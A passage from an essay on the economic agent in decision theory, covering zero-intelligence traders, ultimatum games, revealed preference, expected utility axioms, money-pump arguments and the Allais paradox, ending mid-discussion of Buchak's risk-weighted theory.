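Taxi drivers' hours depend directly on what the drivers want, but in some markets the result depends much less on the people in them. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs that made random bids and offers, without learning or trying to make a profit. With one rule, never to trade at a loss, the programs achieved about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, much the same as business students in the same markets. Without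 the rule they did markedly worse.

A small market helps to explain why. Three farmers can each supply one sack of corn, at costs of £2, £5 and £8. Three buyers each want one sack, and value it at £10, £7 and £4. The most they can gain in total is £10, when the £10 and £7 buyers trade with the £2 and £5 farmers. If all six trade, even at a loss, the sacks are worth £21 to the buyers and cost the farmers £15, so the total gain is only £6. Under the no-loss rule, the £4 buyer can trade only with the £2 farmer, and only if that farmer asks for £4 or less. The £10 buyer can trade with any farmer and often bids high, so he is much more likely to trade. The rule usually keeps out the people with the least to gain, so the traders together gain most of the £10.

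An economist who only wants to know whether such a market achieves most of the gains from trade can therefore leave out nearly everything about the traders. For the same reason, an economist who assumes shrewd profit-seekers and correctly predicts the total gains has learned very little about whether real traders are shrewd. Lehtinen argues more generally that when a result holds across different kinds of individual behaviour, that behaviour need not be what causes it.

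The result has limits. These agents are very thinly specified, but they still have a little self-interest, because they refuse to trade at a loss. Other features of the market are also less robust than the total gain. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that when supply and demand are lopsided, random traders can settle on prices well away from those that economic theory predicts.

### Ultimatum games

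In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a penny out of £10, and a proposer who knew this would offer a penny. Students in rich countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders often refuse offers below about 20 per cent.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, reports results from the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. No society's players behaved as the money-only model predicts. The Machiguenga came closest, because their responders almost never refused a low offer. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New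 Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half the money, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver under an obligation. Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more and where their work depended more on cooperation. A second round of studies, published in 2010, again found higher offers in societies with more market trade.

Proposers may make high offers because they care about fairness or because they fear refusal. A proposer who wants only money, but expects the responder to refuse anything under £4, will offer £4 and keep £6. Researchers can separate the two motives by taking away the responder's right to refuse, which turns the game into a dictator game. Proposers usually give less in that version, so part of the generosity in the ultimatum game is prudence, but many still give something. The refusals are harder to explain by a desire for money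 alone, because a responder who turns down £1 is £1 poorer.

### Varying what was left out

Economists can test whether an omitted motive matters by adding it back at several strengths and seeing whether the conclusion changes by more than they can tolerate. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game dislikes getting less than the proposer, and each pound of the gap feels to her like losing *k* pounds. An offer of *x* pounds out of £10 leaves her 10 − 2*x* pounds behind him, so she accepts it only if *x* is at least *k*(10 − 2*x*). The lowest offer she will accept is 10*k*/(1 + 2*k*). If *k* is zero, she accepts anything. If *k* is 0.1 she wants at least 83 pence, if it is 0.5 she wants £2.50, and if it is 1 she wants £3.33. Even a mild dislike of getting less makes a penny unacceptable, so an economist can't predict offers without knowing something about *k*.

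The same woman might show no sign of this motive in the corn market. She doesn't know what the corn cost the farmer, so she can't tell whether he is gaining more than she is. If she turns down a good price out of pride, he can sell to someone else. Whether an omission matters depends on the strength of the motive, the situation and the conclusion. An economist who has shown that an omission is harmless in one market has to check again before relying on it in another.

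When nobody knows how to write a motive into the model, researchers have to vary the circumstances instead. The experimenters did this when they overpaid the Indian vendors and when they took away the responder's right to refuse. The taxi studies suggest varying the method of measurement too, since Farber got elasticities of opposite sign from the same shifts when he measured earnings in two ways. But none of these checks will reveal a motive that nobody has thought of, so economists still need Mill's comparison with the facts.

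### Models that criticise an argument

A model can also be useful when its conclusion fails this check. In *Economics: Between Prediction and Criticism*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) distinguish two uses of economic theory. Economists can use it to predict an outcome if the outcome follows from every plausible model of the situation, and to criticise an argument if the argument holds under only some of those models, or none. In the ultimatum game, one plausible model includes only money and another includes pride or fairness. Gilboa and colleagues point out that game theory then makes no single prediction, but an economist can use it to criticise the argument that offers are sure to be low because people want money.

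Criticizing an argument usually takes much less information than predicting an outcome. To predict in this sense, an economist has to consider every plausible model, but to show that an argument is incomplete, they need only one plausible model in which it fails. Macaulay's rival proof about rulers who dread being hated was a criticism of this kind, so it didn't matter that he thought its conclusion was false.

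Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a government that uses current sales to estimate the revenue from a planned tax. If people buy 10 million bottles of wine a year, a new tax of £1 a bottle would appear to raise £10 million a year. An economist can object that people will probably buy less wine when it costs more. She may have no idea how much less, and she needs to assume almost nothing about the buyers except that they have other uses for their money. An official could answer, correctly, that people occasionally buy more of something when its price goes up, but he would need evidence that this happens with wine.

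## Replacing motives with consistent preferences

Mill gave his agent a desire for wealth, a dislike of labour and a taste for present luxury. Between the 1860s and the 1950s economists replaced all three with a consistent ranking of the available options. The agent could then represent a nun or a railway company as well as a merchant, but economists could deduce much less about what it would do.

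### From pleasure to choice

In 1866 Jevons traced economics back to "the great springs of human action", which he took to be feelings of pleasure and pain. Mill had gone no further than the desire for wealth and denied that consumption has laws of its own, but Jevons thought economics had to begin with those laws. A quart of water a day keeps a person alive, and a few gallons more are useful for cooking and washing, but beyond that, more water hardly matters. A buyer therefore stops buying when a little more of something would give him no more pleasure than the money it costs. A labourer stops working when the pain of working longer equals the pleasure of what he would earn.

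Jevons still limited the agent to ordinary wants, which he called the lowest rank of feelings. Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay quote him leaving conscience, compassion and religion to other sciences, much as Mill had. But they point out that Mill used mechanics as a model for how economists should reason, whereas Jevons thought that people's minds really worked mechanically.

Jevons admitted that he could hardly conceive of a unit of pleasure. He thought he didn't need one, because a person's mind works like a balance and his choice shows which pleasure was greater. But this makes the pleasure itself look unnecessary. If a man buys tea instead of coffee, Jevons infers that he expected more pleasure from the tea, and the purchase is the only evidence. An economist could use that purchase to predict the man's next one without mentioning pleasure.

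In 1889 Pantaleoni kept pleasure as the motive but saw that it had to mean something more than whatever a person pursues. Otherwise the agent could be an ascetic or a perfect altruist, and nothing would follow about what he will do. In Pantaleoni's example, one contractor offers a workman twice as much as another does for the same work. We can't conclude that the workman will take the better offer unless we add that he finds work painful and pay pleasant.

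He supplied the content partly by arguing that natural selection removes creatures that enjoy what harms them, so that seeking pleasure amounts to preserving oneself. He also drew on observation, including that labour is painful and that further helpings of anything eventually please less. On this basis he considered the agent realistic, and he called people who did not fit, such as hermits and men who prefer lower pay, "anti-economic".

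The argument depends mostly on observed facts. Natural selection may explain why people enjoy food, but it doesn't show that they take the higher of two wages, since a man who accepts the lower one to stay near his brother can still survive and have children.

Pareto objected to the label "anti-economic" in an 1891 letter that Bee and Desmarais-Tremblay describe. He argued that when physicists find that real bodies are elastic, they add a theory of elasticity rather than call the bodies anti-mechanical. He also doubted that people work out the utility of a little more of each good before they buy it, and thought they probably acted more from habit.

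Pareto had stopped asking about motives by 1900, when he published the draft chapters translated as *Summary of Some Chapters of a New Treatise on Pure Economics* (2008). Suppose an ascetic whips himself instead of dining. Jevons's theory implies that he gets more pleasure from the whip, which is hard to believe and even harder to check. Pareto needed to assume only that the man prefers ten strokes to a good dinner. The economist Francis Edgeworth had described the agent as a pleasure machine, whereas Pareto described an agent who always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The philosopher Benedetto Croce had been preparing to dispute Pareto's views, but in a letter reprinted in *Historical Materialism and the Economics of Karl Marx*, he told Pareto that the new chapters had made him give up part of his plan, because they altered some of the points he had thought most doubtful.

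Only the ability to judge means survived from Mill's original description. Even that needed a defence, because without psychology Pareto had no obvious reason to expect people to choose consistently. According to *The road not taken* (Bruni and Sugden, 2007), he had to justify assuming consistent and stable preferences and to say which behaviour economics covers. He did both by appealing to repetition. Someone who buys bread every week can notice her mistakes and correct them, as a scientist corrects a hypothesis. Economics would study repeated actions of this kind and leave less logical ones to sociology. The argument is plausible for bread, but it gives little support for assuming consistency when people choose a trade or a house, which they may do only once.

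### Revealed preference

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to build a theory of consumer behaviour from purchases alone. His approach, known as revealed preference, assumes that if a person chooses one basket of goods when she could have had another, she never chooses the second when she could have had the first. This condition is called the weak axiom.

Suppose a cup of tea and a bun each cost a penny, and a woman with 10 pence to spend buys four cups and six buns. The next week tea costs 2 pence, buns still cost a penny, and she has 14 pence, just enough for the same basket. The weak axiom implies that she won't buy more than four cups. If she bought five cups and four buns, her two choices would conflict, because she could have bought that basket for 9 pence the week before but chose her original basket, which she can still afford.

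If she still has only 10 pence in the second week, she can buy five cups without violating the axiom. Her old basket would now cost 14 pence, which she can't afford, so not buying it reveals nothing about her preferences.

Ross writes in *The Economic Agent* that Samuelson would have preferred not to call the functions he derived "utility" functions, but soon gave in to convention. The functions described what people bought or would buy, and Samuelson said he had no professional interest in why their choices were stable. Ross thinks it is wrong to attribute this stance mainly to the fashion for behaviourism in psychology, because economists had been trying to free themselves from psychology for decades.

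### The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

The choices of the woman in the tea shop reveal only which baskets she ranks higher. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that choices involving risk reveal more. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

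In the usual notation, *L* ≿ *M* means that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M*, and *L* ∼ *M* means that it is indifferent between them. The expression *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* stands for a lottery that gives *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise. A common modern version of the theorem uses four axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | *L* ≿ *M* or *M* ≿ *L*, or both |
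| Transitivity | If the agent likes *L* at least as much as *M*, and *M* at least as much as *N*, it likes *L* at least as much as *N* | If *L* ≿ *M* and *M* ≿ *N*, then *L* ≿ *N* |
| Continuity | If *M* ranks between *L* and *N*, some mixture of *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M* | If *L* ≿ *M* ≿ *N*, then *M* ∼ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* for some *p* from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change the agent's preference between them | *L* ≿ *M* exactly when *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≿ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*, for every *N* and every *p* above 0 and up to 1 |

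Continuity excludes an agent who refuses even the smallest risk of the worst outcome, however good the other possible outcome. Independence requires an agent choosing between two lotteries to ignore what they have in common. Suppose Eve prefers a bicycle to a kettle. If one ticket gives her a 10 per cent chance of the bicycle and another a 10 per cent chance of the kettle, and both give a book otherwise, she must prefer the first ticket.

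According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give every outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*) so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcomes *x*₁ to *xₙ* with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the expected utility is *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + … + *pₙu*(*xₙ*). Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries in this way satisfies the axioms. This is a representation theorem, so it describes an agent's preferences but not how the agent forms them, and Eve may choose by instinct without calculating expected utilities.

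### Building a utility scale

Suppose Eve may win a piano (A), a bicycle (B) or nothing (C), and ranks them in that order. We can set the utility of A at 1 and the utility of C at 0, because the numbers at the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, like those given to the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer.

To find the bicycle's utility, we offer Eve a choice between having it for certain and having some chance of the piano. She keeps the bicycle when the chance of the piano is 60 per cent and gives it up when the chance is 80 per cent. At 70 per cent she is indifferent, so the bicycle's utility is 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a point exists.

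We can now predict which of two tickets she will choose. The first gives her a 50 per cent chance of the piano and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The second gives her an 80 per cent chance of the bicycle and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. She will choose the second because its expected utility is higher.

The axioms lead to the same answer without using utility. Eve thinks the bicycle is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the piano, so by independence she can replace the bicycle in the second ticket with that chance. The ticket then gives her an 80 per cent chance of a 70 per cent chance of the piano, or 56 per cent overall, which is better than 50. This step also assumes that she cares only about the overall chance, so the theory excludes someone who prefers the suspense of two draws to that of one.

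Eve's numbers carry more information than those for tea, coffee and water, where only the order mattered. Her scale can start at a different point or use a different unit, so 10, 80 and 110 would also work for nothing, the bicycle and the piano. The numbers 0, 0.49 and 1 are in the right order but would not work, because they imply that she prefers a 50% chance of the piano, worth 0.5, to getting the bicycle for certain, when she actually prefers the bicycle.

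The 0.7 does not mean the bicycle gives her 70 per cent as much pleasure as the piano. She may love cycling, or she may just dislike gambling and want to be sure of leaving with something. We also cannot compare her 0.7 with another person's, because we chose the ends of each scale ourselves.

Jevons had earlier said that a one-in-ten chance of a day's pleasure should count for a tenth as much as the pleasure itself. He applied this rule to feelings he assumed were already there. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead defined utility so that the rule holds, and proved that four conditions on preferences are enough to make this possible.

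### Savage's derivation of probabilities

Eve knows the chances attached to her tickets, but when she decides whether to carry an umbrella, there is no agreed probability of rain. The American statistician Leonard Savage dealt with such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, the agent chooses between acts, each of which specifies one outcome for each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, keeps Eve dry but gives her something to carry if it rains, and only gives her something to carry if it doesn't.

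We can measure how likely Eve thinks rain is by offering her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if a wheel stops on red. If she is indifferent when red covers 30 per cent of the wheel, her probability of rain is 0.3. Savage's axioms imply that the agent can divide the possible states into as many equally likely parts as the measurement requires, so he did not need a wheel with known chances.

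Savage's best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, is similar to independence. If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, the agent's preference between them depends only on their outcomes in the other states. Savage proved from this and several other axioms that the agent ranks acts by their expected utility, with both the utility function and the probabilities derived from its preferences. Beliefs are therefore no longer a separate starting point for the theory, just as pleasure was no longer one in Pareto's.

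The probabilities are unique only if we also suppose that a prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose £10 is worth twice as much to Eve when it rains, because she then needs a taxi. If *q* is the probability she gives to rain, the bet on rain is worth 2*q* to her, counting £10 on a dry day as 1. The bet on red is worth 0.3 × (2*q* + 1 − *q*). She is indifferent when these are equal, which makes *q* about 0.18. If £10 were worth the same to her in either weather, the same indifference would make *q* 0.3, so we can't tell from her choices between the bets alone which belief she holds.

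### Agents that are not persons

The axioms apply whether Eve wants the piano for herself or for a school, and the agent doesn't have to be a human being. Foley (2002), in *The Strange History of the Economic Agent*, observes that economists treat individuals, households, firms and nations as agents, depending on the problem. Sometimes they divide one person into several agents, such as one who plans today to save next month and another who would rather spend when next month arrives.

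Ross argues that economists have in effect given up the idea that each agent corresponds to one human organism. Jevons's agent was human because his wants arose in his own body, whereas the modern agent is anything to which an economist ascribes a utility function. Ross therefore thinks economists should not be faulted for modelling agents that are unlike people, just as physicists are not faulted for modelling fields instead of rocks and tables. He borrows a comparison with income, which economic theory defines as the most a person could spend in a year without ending it poorer. Economists find this quantity useful because it is theoretical, unlike the salary the person receives.

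Hernández Cervantes (2023), in *Abstraction and Idealization of Homo Economicus*, agrees that the agent of expected utility theory no longer represents human beings. He considers it an advantage that economists can apply the model to non-human agents, but he also finds the agent less and less comprehensive. A navigation program that always picks the quickest route is an agent in this sense. Its utility is the negative of the travel time in minutes, and we don't have to assume that it wants to save time.

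But a firm can make decisions without being an agent. Suppose three partners in a bakery vote on what to buy. Ann ranks a shop first, then a van, then an oven. Bob ranks the van first, then the oven, then the shop. Carol ranks the oven first, then the shop, then the van. Each partner's ranking is consistent, yet a majority prefers the shop to the van, the van to the oven and the oven to the shop. The bakery's preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function can represent them. An economist who models a firm as an agent assumes that something, perhaps a single owner, keeps its decisions consistent. Ross's argument shows that an agent need not be a person, but the assumption of consistency still needs evidence.

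Removing motives also removes information that economists can use. Suppose two workers prefer the early shift, one for the extra pay and the other to be home when school ends. If the employer stops paying extra, the first may change shifts, while the second probably won't. An economist who knew only that both preferred the early shift couldn't predict this difference. The economist could treat "the early shift with extra pay" and "the early shift without it" as separate options, but would then have to observe more choices or ask what each worker wants.

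### Fitting almost any behaviour

Separating options more finely can also make the theory empty. Suppose a customer chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. If the outcomes are the three drinks, he violates transitivity and has no utility function. But we could describe what he gets as "tea when he could have had coffee", "coffee when he could have had water" and "water when he could have had tea". We give each of these a utility of 1 and give 0 to the three options he turned down. He then maximises his utility, but he would have done so whatever he chose, because we would have given the 1s to those choices instead.

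A utility function can fit any record of behaviour if it gives the agent's actual history, from birth to death, a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0. By this standard, a stone rolling down a hill maximises utility. An even simpler function gives every outcome a utility of 0, which treats the agent as indifferent to everything.

The theorems take a set of outcomes as given and do not specify what belongs in it, so they are not at fault. But if we may choose the outcomes after seeing the behaviour, any behaviour can satisfy the axioms. Macaulay accused James Mill of saying only that a man would rather do what he would rather do, and the same criticism applies when the axioms are used this way.

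A finer description is sometimes correct, though. Imagine a guest who takes the small slice of cake when the plate holds a small and a medium one, but the medium slice when there is also a large one. Her choices look inconsistent until we realise that she thinks it rude to take the largest slice. This description also predicts that she will leave the largest biscuit but take the largest cake in a shop. We have no such motive for the customer with the drinks. So an economist who wants to know which differences between options matter to an agent has to ask about motives again, although Pareto had hoped to do without them.

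Eve's tickets raise the same difficulty. Suppose she takes the half chance of the piano after all. A defender of the theory can say that winning nothing is worse after an 80 per cent chance of success, because she would be disappointed, and give that outcome a utility of −0.4. The second ticket is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.48, which is less than 0.5. She may really feel this way, but so far the only evidence for the −0.4 is the choice it explains. The new outcome also fits poorly with the axioms, which require Eve to rank lotteries that give each outcome with any probability, including certainty, because nobody can be certain of winning nothing after an 80 per cent chance of a bicycle.

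To make predictions, the economist has to fix the list of outcomes before looking at the choices and assume that preferences stay the same long enough for one choice to be evidence about the next. The predictions drawn from the weak axiom in the tea shop depended on these assumptions, since a cup of tea counted as the same thing at a penny and at 2 pence. A woman who thought of tea as a treat only when it was expensive might well have bought the fifth cup. When outcomes depend on chance, the economist also needs to know what the agent believes about the odds, or at least assume that her beliefs match the stated ones.

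Economists usually make further assumptions when they study markets. Ross lists the standard ones, including that agents always prefer more of a good to less and that their preferences are convex, which roughly means that they like variety. If the woman in the tea shop is indifferent between ten cups of tea and ten buns, she likes five of each at least as much as either. Because she always prefers more to less, she will also spend all her money in the shop if it is of no use to her elsewhere.

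Consistent preferences alone don't determine how long a man will work. The worker who earned 6 pence an hour stopped after six hours because he was maximising the utility function 6*h* − *h*²/2, where *h* is his hours of work. Its two terms stand for his desire for wealth and his dislike of labour. A man who maximised 6*h* + *h*²/2 would have equally consistent preferences, but he would work all 12 hours.

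## Justifying expected utility as a standard for decisions

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage describe agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, but they don't show that anyone should satisfy the axioms. If Eve finds that her preferences violate an axiom, she can fairly ask why she should change her preferences rather than reject the axiom. Whether the theory's defenders owe her an answer depends on how they use the theory.

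### Describing, advising and interpreting

An economist who uses expected utility to describe people claims that their choices roughly fit it, but many choices don't. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions that some people choose differently when the same options are reworded, and that some misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Such findings count against the description wherever the errors are large enough to make its predictions wrong.

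An adviser who uses the theory to say how Eve should choose can admit that people often break the axioms and still hold that they are making mistakes, just as people's errors in long division don't count against arithmetic. It would count against the advice if someone understood an axiom, saw that she was breaking it and had a good reason to carry on. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write that people who notice they are violating the theory feel strongly compelled to revise their choice. If this were always so, the adviser would have little to worry about.

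An interpreter uses the theory to work out what someone believes and wants from what he does. Donald Davidson argued that we can't attribute beliefs and desires to anyone without taking him to be largely rational. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, for example, Robert runs a hospital and saves as many lives as his budget allows. He accepts every project that costs less than $500,000 a life and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000. We can interpret him as valuing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000, although he may never have let himself think of a figure.

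An interpretation fails if no sensible set of beliefs and desires fits the behaviour, and it tells us little if too many do. Robert's range of $100,000 is harmless, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a more troubling result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Even an interpreter who favours simple explanations can't rule out, from behaviour alone, that a person is trying to get what he least wants. The interpreter has to assume some rationality first, so he can't use his interpretation as evidence that people are rational.

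Of the three, only the adviser has to tell Eve why she should obey the axioms. The usual answer is that if she doesn't, she will lose money and get nothing in return.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, shows how a coffee drinker, Tom, could become vulnerable to one. Cup A has one lump of sugar, cup B has two and cup C has three. Tom can't taste a difference of one lump, and when he can't taste the difference he prefers less sugar, so he prefers A to B and B to C. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he has a sweet tooth, so he prefers C to A.

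Tom is holding cup A. A waiter offers him C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. Tom prefers the new cup each time, so he pays. He now has the cup he started with and is 3 pence poorer, and the waiter can repeat the offers.

The argument assumes that Tom would pay a penny for a cup he prefers. Gustafsson defends this by arguing that if Tom really prefers one cup to another, he would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. What he gives up needn't be money. In Arbital's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth no more than 2.

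Real waiters don't do this, and a real person in Tom's position would soon stop paying. Gustafsson can accept both points, because he is criticising Tom's preferences and doesn't need to predict that Tom will lose money. If Tom stops because he has changed his preferences, he has conceded that something was wrong with the old ones.

Tom might say instead that a cup of A he has paid to get back is different from the cup he began with. Anyone can avoid violating any axiom by dividing outcomes finely enough. The customer who chose tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea could do this too. Gustafsson blocks this by counting two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. That stops the theory from becoming empty, but the argument then depends on a judgment about what a reasonable person may care about, as well as on consistency.

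### If the agent sees the trades coming

Tom can stop this waiter from exploiting him if he knows the whole plan in advance, because he can reason backwards from the last offer. If he is holding B by then, he will pay to swap it for A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A. He prefers C to A, so he will refuse the second offer. He therefore accepts the first offer and keeps C, having paid a penny for a cup he prefers to his original one.

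Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that catches him anyway. The waiter announces three offers, and the first one Tom accepts ends the series:

1. Tom pays a penny and keeps A.
2. Tom swaps A for B, free.
3. Tom swaps A for C, free.

Tom would take C at the third offer, since he prefers it to A. So at the second offer he is choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between A less a penny and B. He prefers A to B by more than a penny, so he pays. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

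Earlier pumps of this kind relied on Tom's predictions of what he would do after an irrational choice, when he would have little reason to trust his own good sense. In the new pump, the rational choice at each stage ends the series, so he needs to trust himself only as long as he has done nothing irrational.

A more determined Tom could resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that. This would work, but Gustafsson objects that Tom would have to act against his own preference at the third offer, when he prefers C, C is free and no further offers are coming. If Tom has come to prefer A, he no longer has the cyclic preferences. If he cares about keeping to his plan for its own sake, Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because whatever reason he had for the plan no longer applies.

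Gustafsson relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on. Not everyone accepts it. Many sensible people value keeping a resolution, and here a man who can keep one is a penny better off than a man who can't. To keep a resolution, though, Tom would have to resist what he wants at that moment, whereas someone who ranked the cups in order would need no willpower.

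Another reply is that money pumps prove too much. Suppose someone offers Eve £1, then £2 instead, then £3, and so on without end. She can stop and keep the money at any point, but if she accepts every offer she has to give it all back and pay a fee. More money is always better, so she seems bound to keep accepting and end up paying the fee, although nothing is wrong with her preferences. Gustafsson answers that Eve can foresee this. If it were rational to accept every later offer, accepting the first would amount to paying the fee, so she should refuse it. Rationality therefore can't require her to accept them all. It is less clear where she should stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should walk away at once with nothing, which protects her from exploitation but passes up a certain gain.

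### Options an agent cannot rank

Tom ranks his cups inconsistently, but an agent may also have no ranking at all. Suppose Eve is choosing between a job as a nurse and a job in an orchestra, both paying £30,000, and can't say which she prefers. If she were indifferent, adding £100 to the nurse's salary should make her prefer nursing. But she still can't say which she prefers, so she isn't indifferent.

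This is not necessarily a fault. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that tests of this kind need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and that the obstacle arguably appears only if the person's preferences are complete after all. If Eve's preferences were complete, her lack of a preference between the orchestra and nursing at either salary would be indifference. But she prefers the better-paid nursing post to the other, so her preferences would violate transitivity.

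A simple pump can take money from Eve but can't force her to lose it. She might swap nursing for the orchestra, and then the orchestra for nursing at £29,900. Neither swap goes against her preferences, and together they cost her £100. But she could just as well stop after the first. Gustafsson therefore adds a rule of precaution. Eve should not give up something certain for a further choice that might leave her with a worse version of it and can't leave her with anything she prefers. He then has someone who controls both posts make her four offers while she holds the nursing post at £30,000. As before, the first one she accepts ends the series:

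1. Nursing at £29,900.
2. Nursing at £29,800.
3. The orchestra at £30,000.
4. The orchestra at £29,900.

At the fourth offer she can't rank the orchestra at £29,900 against the post she holds, so she might take either. Refusing the third offer could therefore cost her £100 of an orchestra salary and gain her nothing she prefers, so she would accept it as a precaution. At the second offer she then chooses between nursing at £29,800 and the orchestra at £30,000, and again might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her nursing for £29,800, so she would accept £29,900 as a precaution, even though she could have had £30,000 by refusing every offer.

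Eve has a better reply to this than Tom had. She can adopt a policy of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has refused the orchestra at £30,000, she won't take it at £29,900, so she can safely refuse all four offers. She never has to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the lower-paid orchestra post to the post she already has.

Gustafsson objects that the better-paid orchestra post is gone by the fourth offer, so taking the worse one can't be irrational just because the better-paid one was once available. That may be right, but Eve only needs to know that she won't take the worse one. A driver who is certain she will stop at red lights has no reason to avoid roads that have them. Gustafsson replies that his case for precaution doesn't depend on what Eve expects to do, but this seems more like a reason to doubt the rule.

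The essay *There are no coherence theorems* raises a related objection, that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems because they depend on assumptions that may be false. According to the essay, the case for completeness needs an assumption that is probably false. The case for completeness is certainly weaker than the case against cycles, and this affects other axioms because Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for transitivity in full and for independence in the form the representation theorem requires. His arguments against Tom's cycle and against the best-known violation of independence don't need completeness. He has no sure-loss argument for continuity.

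### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published that violation in 1953. It involves four lotteries, which we can set out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Third | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
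| Fourth | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer the first lottery to the second, because a million for certain is hard to give up. They also prefer the fourth to the third, because the prize is five times as large and the chance of winning is only slightly lower, at 10 per cent instead of 11.

No utility function fits both choices. Winning nothing can be given a utility of 0, and the two prizes utilities of *u*(1) and *u*(5). An expected utility maximiser who prefers the first lottery must have *u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1), which simplifies to 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5). Preferring the fourth lottery requires the opposite, 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1).

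The table shows that independence is the axiom at fault. The lotteries in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where one pays $1 million for certain and the other gives a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. On the other 89 tickets, both lotteries in the first pair pay $1 million and both in the second pay nothing. Independence requires Eve to ignore those shared tickets and make the same choice in both pairs.

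Expected utility fails here as a description of people. Savage's own experience suggests why this needn't matter to an adviser. He reports in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he made the common choices when he first saw the problem. Then he set the lotteries out by ticket number, saw that the two pairs differed only in the prize on the 89 tickets that pay the same in both lotteries of a pair, and decided that his second choice had been an error. Allais looked at the same structure and thought the common choices were perfectly reasonable. Careful reflection therefore doesn't settle whether those choices are mistaken, so the adviser needs an argument for following expected utility.

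### Buchak's defence

The American philosopher Lara Buchak sided with Allais in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that Eve's utilities measure how much Eve wants each outcome, and her probabilities measure how likely she thinks it is. Eve will get only one of the outcomes, and neither measure determines how much weight she should give to the worst one. Two people could have the same utilities and probabilities, and one could still be more cautious. Expected utility theory can represent caution only by supposing that further gains matter less and less to a person.

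Buchak therefore adds a third element, a function *r* that converts probabilities into weights. Eve starts with the utility of the worst outcome. She then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by *r* of the probability of doing at least as well as the better one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain gains get less weight than their probability, so Eve is cautious.

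Suppose the million has a utility of 1 and the $5 million a utility of 2. The first lottery is then worth 1 to Eve. The second offers a 99 per cent chance of at least 1 unit of utility and a 10 per cent chance of 1 more, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10², or 0.9901. The third is worth 0.11², or 0.0121, and the fourth is worth 2 × 0.10², or 0.02. Eve therefore prefers the first to the second and the fourth to the third, as Allais's subjects do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would value the second lottery at 1.09 and choose it over the certain million.

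The main answer to Buchak is that a person like this will pay money for nothing when the risk is resolved in stages. We can show this by using Allais's prizes in Gustafsson's money pump for independence. Eve holds the first lottery, which gives her $1 million for certain. Someone tells her that he is about to draw a ticket, and that if its number is 11 or lower, he will offer to swap her million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If she pays him $1,000 now, he will cancel the draw.

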